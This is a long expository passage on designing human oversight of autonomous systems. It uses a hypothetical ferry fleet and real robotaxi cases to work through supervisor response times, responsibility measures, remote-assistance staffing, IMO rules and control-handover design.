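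The supervisor has much less time if another ferry is approaching head-on at the same speed. If each ferry needs 75 metres to stop, they have 450 metres left before both must brake, which they cover in 37.5 seconds at a combined 12 metres a second. The machine takes 20 of those seconds, leaving the supervisor 17.5, half the median response time.

The supervisor therefore can't be the safeguard against a collision. The ferry has to begin stopping by itself when the time runs out, whether or not anyone has answered. The supervisor can still help, for example by recognising that the obstacle is floating weed and sparing the passengers a sudden stop.

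But a supervisor who can cancel the stop can also do harm. Hawkins and colleagues warn that operators who don't understand why a machine is acting as it does may override safe behaviour and create a danger. Preventing people from overriding the machine can also be dangerous. The Safety Critical Systems Club cites an aircraft whose software prevented the crew from using the thrust reversers, which help to slow it, even though it was on the ground. It ran off the runway and people died. The company needs to know how often supervisors cancel necessary stops and how often they correct mistaken ones.

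When late responses are rare, it takes many drills to estimate how often they happen. If a company runs *n* independent drills and sees no late responses, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate of late responses is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one response in 100 is late would therefore take about 300 drills with no late responses. The company should run the drills unannounced during ordinary shifts, because a supervisor who expects an alert will answer it faster.

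### How much the supervisor decides

At the berth, a supervisor has plenty of time but may have little influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's share of causal responsibility. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the action finally taken, p(z) is the probability of each possible action, and the sum runs over all of them. If one action is certain, the entropy is 0. If two actions are equally likely, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, once one knows Y, the machine's contribution. The human's score is

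H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

A score of 0 means that the machine's contribution completely determines the action. A score of 1 means that the action is independent of the machine.

Suppose that in 1,000 departures the invented ferries advise holding 100 times and leaving 900 times. The supervisor makes every final decision, holding in 95 of the first group and 9 of the second. The ferries therefore hold 104 times in all, which gives H(Z) = 0.482 bits. When the advice is to hold, the supervisor departs from it 5% of the time, an entropy of 0.286 bits. When it is to leave, the supervisor departs from it 1% of the time, an entropy of 0.081 bits. Weighting these by how often each kind of advice occurs gives

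H(Z|Y) = 0.1 × 0.286 + 0.9 × 0.081 = 0.101 bits

and a score of 0.101/0.482, or about 0.21. The supervisor always has the final say but contributes only about a fifth of the uncertainty about what happens. After an accident, people might still give the supervisor most of the blame.

Even 0.21 may be too high, because Y in the full model includes the machine's measurements and analysis as well as its advice. If the supervisor disagrees with the advice only because of a visibility reading from the ferry, the disagreement would be predictable from that reading and the score would fall. A separate view from shore is therefore valuable in this model too.

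Douer and Meyer applied the model to a hypothetical weapon whose operator decides whether to attack what it has detected. If the operator and the machine's designers agree about how bad each kind of error would be, the operator's score falls below 0.2 once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and approaches 0 at about three times. If they disagree strongly, the operator has reason to rely less on the machine, and the score can rise to between 0.4 and 0.5 even when the machine is three times as sensitive. The score is the same whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it, because the model leaves out time, a serious omission for any decision with a deadline. Douer and Meyer also assume that the system's behaviour is stable and, in the weapon calculation, that the operator is perfectly rational.

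A more basic objection is that random overriding raises the score. Suppose the supervisor reverses one piece of advice in 10, chosen at random. The supervisor then holds in 90 of the 100 departures when the advice is to hold and in 90 of the other 900, and the score rises from 0.21 to 0.69. If the advice was always right, the supervisor has made 100 mistakes. The measure counts as a human contribution any variation in the decisions that the machine's advice doesn't explain, even if it makes the decisions worse.

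The opposite problem is that a useful supervisor can get a low score. Suppose the supervisor judges the fog from independent instruments, and supervisor and ferry have both always been right. They have never disagreed, so the score is 0, but the supervisor would still catch the ferry's first mistake. The score alone therefore doesn't prove whether a supervisor is useful. To find out, the company has to look at who was right when they disagreed and what the supervisor does when the ferry is wrong.

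### Measured and felt responsibility

The rectangle experiment tested this model. Each of the 60 students worked with a less accurate computer and a more accurate one, doing 50 practice trials and 50 that counted with each. Douer and Meyer calculated a score from the students' choices and compared it with the score of someone who made the best possible use of the computer's verdict.

| Student's sensitivity | Computer's sensitivity | Best score | Measured score |
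|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The largest gap is in the second row, for the students who did worse than the computer alone. They overestimated their own ability and so influenced the outcome more than they should have. In a second experiment, 30 other students with a sensitivity of 1 repeated this condition and scored 0.43. When a computer with the same sensitivity instead used a threshold so cautious that it flagged 65% of the good items, the students relied on it much less and scored 0.85, against a best score of 0.73. Comparing the measured score with the best score partly answers the objection about random overriding, because it can show that a score is too high. But an assessor must know how accurate the person and the machine each are to calculate the best score, and accuracy is much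 harder to measure in a foggy harbour than in a laboratory.

Students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with a sensitivity of 1 gave an average of 4.3 with the less accurate computer and 2.5 with the more accurate one. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with measured scores. However, the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the computer was than on how much they had actually contributed. The students made harmless judgments about rectangles and learned after each one whether they were right, so they may have assessed their influence better than a ferry supervisor could.

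Feeling responsible may not make people act. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a driver study in which respondents said they accepted responsibility when using an automated vehicle. Yet their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what happens, had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control in an incident. The more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to do so. A company therefore shouldn't treat a supervisor's sincere statement, "I'm responsible for these ferries," as evidence that the supervisor will intervene.

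### Meaningful human control

According to the theory of *meaningful human control*, people can still have control of the ferry even if it has to stop itself. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

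Either condition can hold when nobody is steering. If the ferry stops for an obstacle because its designers, its owners and the harbour authority all judged that it should, its behaviour tracks their reasons. If the person who approved the stopping rule understood how the ferry detects obstacles and how that detection can fail, tracing may hold too. But having a supervisor with an override button and 17.5 seconds to use it might satisfy neither condition.

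Tracking is difficult to judge because people close to the machine and people farther away have different reasons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, calls these people proximal and distal. The invented ferry's supervisor is fairly close to it, while its designers, regulators and the public are farther away. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track the nearer reasons perfectly and still fail to track the more distant ones. The ferry might follow its supervisor's wish to keep the timetable and leave in fog that the harbour authority would consider unsafe. According to one argument in the same paper, the reasons that count are those people ought to act on, whatever actually motivates them. That would rule out the supervisor's wish to keep the timetable, but an assessor would still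 have to decide what people ought to care about.

Calvert's nine principles for applying the theory include both conditions, a distinction between proximal and distal people, and clear roles for the human and the machine. He also adds redundancy, which the theory had not included, because some systems can cause a catastrophe if a single safeguard fails. The ferry's automatic stop is an example. The principles are useful to a designer, but they don't give an assessor a threshold for tracking or tracing. Calvert and colleagues had earlier proposed a score for tracing in automated driving, based on how far each person involved with the car can exert meaningful control. A score makes two designs easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the pass mark. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using an experiment to compare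 two ways of sharing control in partially automated driving. It combines drivers' behaviour with their own sense of control.

### Testing whether oversight works

Chiodo and colleagues try to make "human in the loop" precise by borrowing from the theory of computation. They treat the person as an oracle, an outside source that a program can consult, and ask how the person's answers can affect the result. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can only stop the program or let it finish. In an *endpoint action*, the program consults the person once, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the result. In *involved interaction*, the program consults the person repeatedly, with no limit fixed in advance, and the answers can change what it does next.

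They generally favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice and correct errors, though they concede that it also makes it harder to work out afterwards who caused what. Involved interaction could suit planning the next day's ferry routes, but not avoiding an obstacle, when the supervisor may not have time to answer even one question. The word "trivial" is also misleading in safety work, because a supervisor who can only stop a ferry, with no say in how it steers, could still prevent a drowning.

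The classification is also hard to check. Chiodo and colleagues observe that it is easy to show that a system consults a person but much harder to show how much the person's answer matters. Their example is a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender seemed to make the final decision on each loan but relied heavily on the agency's automated score, so the court treated the decision as solely automated.

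The same difficulty affects the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use. Among other things, they must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and count how many errors the overseers notice and correctly override.

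Checklists cost little and catch obvious gaps. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists several suitable checks, including whether a company has documented its oversight arrangements, whether users can switch AI functions off and whether the system records its actions. The invented ferries could pass all these checks even though nearly one in 10 supervisor responses came too late. Experiments would reveal the late responses, but Langer and colleagues note that they are expensive, need specialist skills and may not carry over from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, such as by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. In safety-critical work, even a clear checklist result isn't enough, and if the safety of a decision depends on a supervisor, the company should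 test the supervisor making it.

The ferry company could test supervisors in a simulator on unsafe departures in fog. Supervisors would judge some departures from the shore instruments alone and others after the ferry had wrongly advised leaving. Suppose the ferry wrongly clears one unsafe departure in 10, and supervisors also miss one in 10 when they judge alone, but five in 10 when the ferry has advised leaving. Together, the ferry and supervisor would clear five unsafe departures in 100, compared with one in 100 if their mistakes were independent.

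## Deciding when an autonomous system needs people behind it

An autonomous system can also depend on people who never judge a particular departure or manoeuvre. Nobody approves a passenger lift's trips, for example, but an engineer decided how much weight it may carry, technicians inspect it, and someone answers the alarm when it sticks between floors. *Implicit human management* is the work of keeping a machine safe by setting its limits, answering its requests, recovering it and maintaining it, without approving its individual decisions. A company that overlooks this work may believe that its machine runs by itself and employ too few people to look after it.

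### The forms it takes

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, depend heavily on people who help them from a distance. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about these workers. His office published the replies in a single file. The first is Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks.

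People set a fleet's limits by choosing the streets, speeds and weather in which it may operate. They can also tighten those limits at short notice. Zoox says in its reply that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available if those staff have too much to do.

Someone has to monitor the fleet as a whole, even if nobody watches any one vehicle. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests comparing vehicles with one another, because strange behaviour in a few of them may be a sign of a cyberattack or another fault. If vehicles keep straying outside their operating domain, the company has to change something, such as its requirements or operator training.

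*Remote assistance* means answering a vehicle's requests for information or advice. Suppose a car run by Motional encounters unfamiliar traffic controls where it is picking someone up. It stops and sends remote staff a picture of the situation and a proposed plan. According to Motional, a staff member can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it finds that safe. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of these interactions in 2022 and, after software improvements, account for about 6% now. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the cars ask for help less often.

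Recovery begins when a vehicle has crashed or got stuck. In Santa Monica, California, a car run by Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Maintenance can create dangers as well as remove them. The Safety Critical Systems Club warns that technicians may put a machine into a special configuration to work on it and forget to change it back. For example, a technician might switch off a ferry's collision avoidance to test the engines at the berth and forget to turn it back on. This would affect every later crossing, even though the technician made no decision about any of them.

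### When a machine needs people

A machine needs people behind it if it will foreseeably meet situations outside its operating domain that it can't deal with alone. Fog is foreseeable in a harbour, but an autonomous ferry needs no help with it if it can return to the nearest berth and wait. If a rope gets caught round its propeller, someone has to come out in a boat. Designers can predict that such situations will occur without predicting each one. The Star reported in August 2026, as Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities, that the company's cars kept meeting unexpected situations they had no set response to (*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*).

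People easily overestimate what a machine can handle alone. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a paper on warships, Frizell and Weir (2024) argue that a system is autonomous only within the boundary of a particular task. If designers draw that boundary too narrowly, they hide the need for an operator whose skills are current and who knows what is going on. The hypothetical ferry may need nobody to steer it across the harbour, but carrying passengers also means responding if one of them has a heart attack on the way.

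Frizell and Weir are wary of any design in which a person steps in at short notice, because automation tends to fail in the situations that are hardest to understand. Adding an automatic recovery system may not help, because if it fails too, the person steps in even later, as the third line of defence, with more damage done and less time to understand the situation. They would rather keep an operator in control throughout, or trust the machine so fully that nobody expects a person to step in even when it fails.

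Remote assistance for robotaxis fits neither option, since the car drives alone but is designed to receive help. If the car has already stopped when help arrives, the person has time to look around, which can avoid the worst of the problem. That works only if the car is safe where it stopped. The Safety Critical Systems Club points out that a car isn't safe in a motorway lane or on a level crossing, and a ferry stopped in a shipping channel could drift into a tanker's path. Stopped vehicles can also endanger people outside them. Axios, in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), raised the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. If stopping is dangerous, a company needs people who can respond quickly, and probably some who can reach the vehicle in person.

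Sometimes the law settles the question by requiring a named person, however capable the machine is. Shipping is the main example.

### Losing the support

A company that needs people behind its machine may come to rely on them too much. The Safety Critical Systems Club's objective PLT2-3 guards against this: "Unavailability or unreliability of interacting items does not make the platform unsafe." Interacting items are things outside the platform that it works with, and the Club's discussion includes a central control entity that the platform contacts regularly. Under this objective, the ferries must not endanger anyone if they lose the shore centre or receive a wrong answer from it.

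A company may employ supervisors because a stopped ferry is in danger until someone gets it moving. Losing the supervisor then makes the ferry unsafe, so the company has to remove the danger in some other way. It could let the ferry continue to the nearest berth alone as its minimum-risk action, or keep it out of the shipping channel when the data link is weak. If the shore centre has no staff, ferries at their berths should stay there. Supervisors can still shorten a delay, but nobody's life should depend on how fast they respond.

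Aurora has a similar rule for its trucks. If a specialist doesn't respond to a request, the truck should remain safe, and it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Losing support can also make a machine unsafe gradually. The Club gives the example of a machine that needs regular contact with a control centre to keep up with changes in its surroundings. Without that contact, its performance might slowly decline until it was no longer safe. The Club suggests warning the operator first, then putting the machine into a safe state, which might mean taking it out of service.

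### What seven companies told a senator

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles could drive safely without remote help and would reject dangerous advice. If that is true, they satisfy both halves of PLT2-3. The comparison below combines their replies with answers to later questions, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Latency here is the one-way travel time of a message between the vehicle and the person, in milliseconds (ms).

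| Company | What remote staff may do | Latency | Location and driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given | US; US licence |
| May Mobility | Advise | Usually 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | US; US licence |
| Motional | Advise | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | US; US licence, except a few people with disabilities |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms | US; US licence |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | US; US licence |
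| Waymo | Advise; can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, but never has outside training | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | About half in the US and half in the Philippines; local licence |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst | US; US licence |

Latency matters much more for remote driving than for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard gives a latency limit for remote assistance. Tesla says its operators take control only from a standstill and after other options have failed, so that they can move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Still, Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that described remote driving, and it gave no latency figures.

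A person giving remote advice usually takes far longer to respond than the message takes to travel. Waymo says its agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they spend looking at the scene. An extra 100 ms of network delay for agents in the Philippines is a small part of that.

Training and working hours vary between companies. Motional's training lasts about 60 days, and Waymo makes its agents requalify every six months. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff work shifts of under eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. None of the companies supplied evidence that its arrangement keeps errors below a particular rate.

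Every company declined to disclose how often its vehicles get human help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changes the vehicle's plan, and Waymo withheld that as confidential too.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if none of them is ever idle. The cars therefore can't be getting continuous human help. But these figures don't show how many answers the agents give, so we can't tell from them how many mistakes to expect. At an error rate of one in 1,000, agents would give about 400 wrong answers a week if every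 ride needed one answer, and about four if only one ride in 100 did.

Markey's office concludes that the companies do rely on people and that no federal standards govern this reliance. As evidence, it points out that vehicles often pull over when they lose contact with remote staff. This shows that the service depends on remote staff, but it is weak evidence that the driving is unsafe without them, since PLT2-3 would recommend pulling over. The office's point about regulation is stronger, though there are some rules. Zoox says it follows California's training requirements for remote staff, and it operates under a federal exemption that allows remote guidance and has its own training and reporting requirements.

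Waymo says the car always makes the final decision and can use or reject what remote agents tell it. The agents don't monitor particular vehicles. They answer a question and return to a common pool. In 2025 the testing firm TÜV SÜD audited this programme for Waymo and confirmed that its policies and practices followed industry guidance on remote assistance, though following that guidance doesn't guarantee that the agents' answers are correct.

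### A wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required drivers to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed, and nobody crashed.

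In practice, the agent's answer determined what the car did, although Waymo could say that the agent only supplied a fact and the car made the decision. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, as in an example Waymo gives. But it has much less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because its own assessment was uncertain, so its ability to reject bad advice is a poor safeguard against this kind of mistake. If an answer like this one determines what the car does, the agent is making part of an individual decision, and the company should list, test and record that part as it would any other.

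The incident supports the main point made by Markey's office, that remote staff have real influence, but gives less support to its concerns about overseas staff and slow connections. The office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether high latency meant the agent saw an outdated picture. But the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's US centres have the shorter latency. The NTSB has reported nothing about the agent's licence or the connection, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

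Removing the agent wouldn't necessarily have made the car safe either. Waymo had already found a software fault that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company updated the software on November 17 and believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The Austin incident happened eight weeks after the update.

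A human agent who wrongly tells a car to wait delays it by a minute or so, but one who wrongly tells it to go may cause it to hit a child. Waymo could therefore let one agent keep a car waiting but require two to agree, each without seeing the other's answer, before a car passes something that might be a school bus. The company would need enough staff to provide the second opinion.

### How many supervisors

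In February 2026, Waymo had 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The ratio may have changed since then. Waymo had expanded to 13 metropolitan areas by September but had not disclosed its exact fleet size, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Another company can't simply copy the ratio, which would give the 12 invented ferries little more than a quarter of a supervisor.

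The ferry company should first estimate how much work the ferries will create for supervisors. Suppose each ferry makes 1.5 requests an hour and each request takes a supervisor 4 minutes. The 12 ferries then create 12 × 1.5 × 4 = 72 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 1.2 supervisors. One supervisor would fall further behind every hour. Two could keep up on average, but some requests would have to wait because they arrive irregularly.

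A formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges gives the probability of waiting. For a load *a* and *c* supervisors, the Erlang C formula is

P(wait) = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B)

where

B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

With three supervisors, B = (1.2³/6) × 3/1.8 = 0.48. The other terms add up to 1 + 1.2 + 0.72 = 2.92, so the probability is 0.48/3.40, or about 14%.

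| Supervisors | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait among those that wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 5.0 minutes | 37% |
| 3 | 40% | 14% | 2.2 minutes | 9% |
| 4 | 30% | 4% | 1.4 minutes | 2% |

Cutting three supervisors to two to save a salary would more than triple the proportion of requests that wait, even if each of the three is idle 60% of the time. Even with four supervisors, an urgent alert about an obstacle shouldn't join this queue, because a minute's wait would use up nearly all of the 67.5 seconds the supervisor has.

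The figures include only supervisors who are at their desks. When one of three takes a break, the chance of a wait rises to 45%, the figure for two. May Mobility's staff work for 6 hours 55 minutes between arriving at 9:45 and leaving at 6:00, or about 84% of the time. With similar breaks, the ferry company would need four people on each shift to keep three at their desks.

The formula also assumes that any supervisor can answer any request, that the time each answer takes varies in a particular way, and that the number of callers is unlimited. With only 12 ferries, this last assumption makes the formula slightly overestimate waiting times, since a ferry already in the queue isn't making new requests. The formula also assumes that requests are independent of one another, which is much more dangerous.

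### When everyone asks at once

Suppose fog comes down quickly and all 12 ferries ask for help at the same moment. Three supervisors handle three requests at a time, and each request takes 4 minutes. The last three ferries wait 12 minutes and get their answers after 16. A fourth supervisor cuts the ordinary chance of waiting from 14% to 4%, but reduces the longest wait in the fog only to 8 minutes. To keep it to 4 minutes, the company would need six supervisors, who would have very little to do on a clear day.

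Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. The company could keep ferries at their berths when the forecast is bad, or have one supervisor make a single decision for the whole fleet, such as sending every ferry to its nearest free berth. A fleet-wide decision would take a few minutes of work instead of 48, but a mistake would affect all 12 ferries, so the company should prepare and test such instructions in advance.

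On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that choice. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledged that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that slow answers sometimes added to the congestion.

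Waymo told Markey that its cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed, as an extra safety check. On an ordinary day this takes a few seconds of an agent's time. In the power cut, the same fault affected a large part of one city's fleet, and a car could meet one dark traffic signal after another. If, for illustration, each answer took 10 seconds and 43 cars sent requests to one agent at the same time, the last car would wait seven minutes for the agent to reach it.

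Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who blamed the stoppage on an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. The calculation supports him, although the managers also had to plan for the software's tendency to request confirmation. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the stoppage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote assistance.

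The delays affected emergency services as well as Waymo's passengers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes a later city hearing about the power cut, which heard of at least three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stopped cars also obstructed fire crews on two calls. Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews. Because emergency crews have the most urgent need to get a car moved, a company should give such a hotline its own staff, who don't also answer requests from the cars.

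Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could try to help a car that is still blocked by another. On the ferries, the supervisor might need to move the ferry occupying a berth before helping the one waiting for it.

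The power cut also exposes a gap in PLT2-3. This objective usually concerns a single vehicle, so a car that stops and waits for an answer may satisfy it even when dozens of cars doing the same block an ambulance. A company with a fleet should ask what would happen if all its vehicles lost support at once.

### A named master

Shipping regulators give more weight to having one responsible person. The IMO's code for autonomous ships keeps a human master responsible throughout, whereas a Waymo agent deals with a car for a few seconds and is never in charge of it. The people who manage the ship's operations, aboard or remotely, should also be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it if necessary (Shipping Telegraph, *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*, 2026), which is closer to supervision than to implicit management.

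According to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code is still voluntary, but the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 1, 2030, that would take effect on January 1, 2032. Meanwhile, governments are to gain experience with the voluntary version.

Naming a master makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough people to do the work. A master in charge of 12 ships in fog would face the same queue as the ferry supervisors. The code's certificates may help more. Its text, in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), recommends that a remote operations centre have a separate certificate for each ship it operates, following a survey that tests the ship and the centre together. The ship's certificate should come with a summary of how its tasks are allocated and a list of the centres approved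 to operate it. If the invented company followed this practice, it couldn't add a thirteenth ferry without an inspector visiting the shore centre. The inspector could ask how many requests the centre can handle, and how it would cope if all 13 ferries sent requests at once.

The code also includes recovery in the plan for failure. A ship that can't stay within its operational envelope, the code's term for the ship's capabilities and limitations, should enter a predefined *fallback state*. The *fallback response* covers entering that state, staying there safely and eventually recovering from it. In San Francisco, by contrast, Waymo and city officials agreed that removing disabled cars depended too much on emergency crews. To plan the whole response, the ferry company would need a workboat and crew on call before it allowed a ferry to stop in the middle of the harbour.

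## Designing the transfer of control

A supervisor who takes over from an autonomous ferry in thickening fog needs enough time and needs to know the reason for the alert and who is in control. The hypothetical ferry company can provide these only if it plans the transfer beforehand, including what the ferry does if nobody responds. Hawkins and colleagues start from a model with four states, defined by whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its operating domain.

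### Four states and the moves between them

Each of the four states can change into any of the other three, which makes 12 transitions. Some transitions share an assessment, so all 12 fit into eight rows.

| From | To | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | Autonomous, outside | Riskier; another transition should follow in due course |
| Autonomous, inside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Safe if a person takes over successfully and in time |
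| Autonomous, outside | Autonomous, inside | Lowers the risk; the machine may actively seek it |
| Autonomous, outside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should be safe; ends a period of high risk |
| Not autonomous, inside | Autonomous, inside | Normal |
| Not autonomous, outside | Autonomous, inside | Normal |
| Not autonomous, either side | Not autonomous, other side | Should be safe |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, outside | Should never happen |

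In the last row, a machine under human control starts to make its own decisions in conditions where nobody has shown it is fit to do so. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to an error in detection or processing.

The fourth row seems too generous. A person who takes over after the machine has left its domain needs a successful handover at least as much as one who takes over earlier, because conditions are probably worse and there may be less time. The company should apply the condition in the second row to every transfer from machine to person.

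Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a ship that can navigate itself only where the channel is wide enough. As the channel narrows and widens, the ship repeatedly hands control to its crew and takes it back. It may keep control where the channel is too narrow for it, or give up control where the channel is wide but the crew isn't ready. One remedy is to choose a route with wider channels, so that the ship hands over less often. A chart also shows the channel's width in advance, so the crew can know when they will have to take over, an advantage the ferries lack in fog.

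### Recognising the edge of the domain

All of this depends on the machine detecting that it is near the edge of its operating domain. Often it can't measure the relevant condition directly and has to use a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose domain has a maximum intensity of rain. The car's wipers already have a rain sensor and switch to rapid wiping in rain somewhat lighter than the maximum, so engineers can treat rapid wiping as the edge. But an update that made the wipers switch only in heavier rain, perhaps because drivers found them annoying, could accidentally enlarge the car's domain and make the proxy unsafe.

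Domains can also have complicated boundaries. Software that detects tumours might be fit for use only on patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because its makers had no suitable data on anyone else. A 55-year-old would then be outside the domain, even though some younger and older patients are inside it. Designers may prefer a simpler boundary that lies inside the real one. For example, if a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, its designers might limit only the wind speed, to 12 km/h. They would then have to show that gusts above 20 km/h don't occur when the wind is below 12 km/h.

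The distance between the limit the machine uses and the real one is its *safety margin*. Suppose tests show that the invented ferries are fit to decide for themselves in visibility of 400 metres or more. The visibility sensor can read 50 metres too high, and it averages its readings over time, which delays them by a minute. In the worst fog on record, visibility fell by 40 metres a minute. It could fall by another 110 metres in the 165 seconds that the company allows for a supervisor's response. The margin is then

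50 + 40 + 110 = 200 metres

so the ferry should alert a supervisor when the sensor reads 600 metres.

A wide margin leads to unnecessary handovers. If visibility falls below 600 metres on 60 days a year but below 400 on only 15, the handovers on 45 of those 60 days turn out to be unnecessary. Each handover takes up a supervisor's time and carries some risk, and too many could lead supervisors to treat the alert as a formality.

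If visibility readings alternate between 590 and 610 metres every minute, control of a ferry with a single limit of 600 metres could switch 60 times an hour. Engineers prevent this with *hysteresis*, using different conditions for leaving a state and returning to it. The ferry could request a handover at 600 metres but offer to resume control only after visibility has stayed above 700 metres for 10 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest biasing hysteresis towards recognising the limit early.

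Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to examine four situations at the edge of the machine's operating domain: approaching it from inside, crossing it outwards, approaching it from outside and crossing back in. In each, the machine may detect the edge too early or too late, report an edge that isn't there or miss a real one, or keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough. If it misses the edge on the way out, the ferry operates autonomously outside its domain without anyone knowing. If it wrongly detects a return, it can cause one of the transitions that should never happen. Tests can only sample a complicated edge, so they recommend simulation and analysis as well.

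### A handover in six steps

On the invented ferries, a handover could go like this:

1. The ferry warns a supervisor when the visibility reading falls to 600 metres, while it can still operate safely by itself.
2. It gives the reason, which is that visibility is 600 metres and falling and its limit is 400. It also shows its position, nearby traffic and what it will do if nobody answers.
3. The shore system checks that a supervisor is at the desk, isn't handling another ferry and has live pictures and a working data link.
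4. The supervisor accepts with a deliberate action that is hard to perform by accident. Silence never counts as acceptance.
5. The ferry keeps control until it receives the acceptance. It then confirms the change, and every screen in the shore centre shows the supervisor's name beside that ferry.
6. If nobody has accepted after 165 seconds, the ferry starts its minimum-risk action.

The fifth step avoids a gap in which the ferry has given up control and the supervisor hasn't yet taken over, and an overlap in which both act. Hawkins and colleagues warn that unclear authority during a transfer can lead to unexpected actions and to *mode confusion*, or uncertainty about who is in control.

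This kind of readiness check shows only that a supervisor is present and has the means to act. Designers could also test understanding by having the supervisor mark the nearest hazard on the screen before accepting control. That would take a few seconds, which the company would have to include in its drills.

### Air France 447

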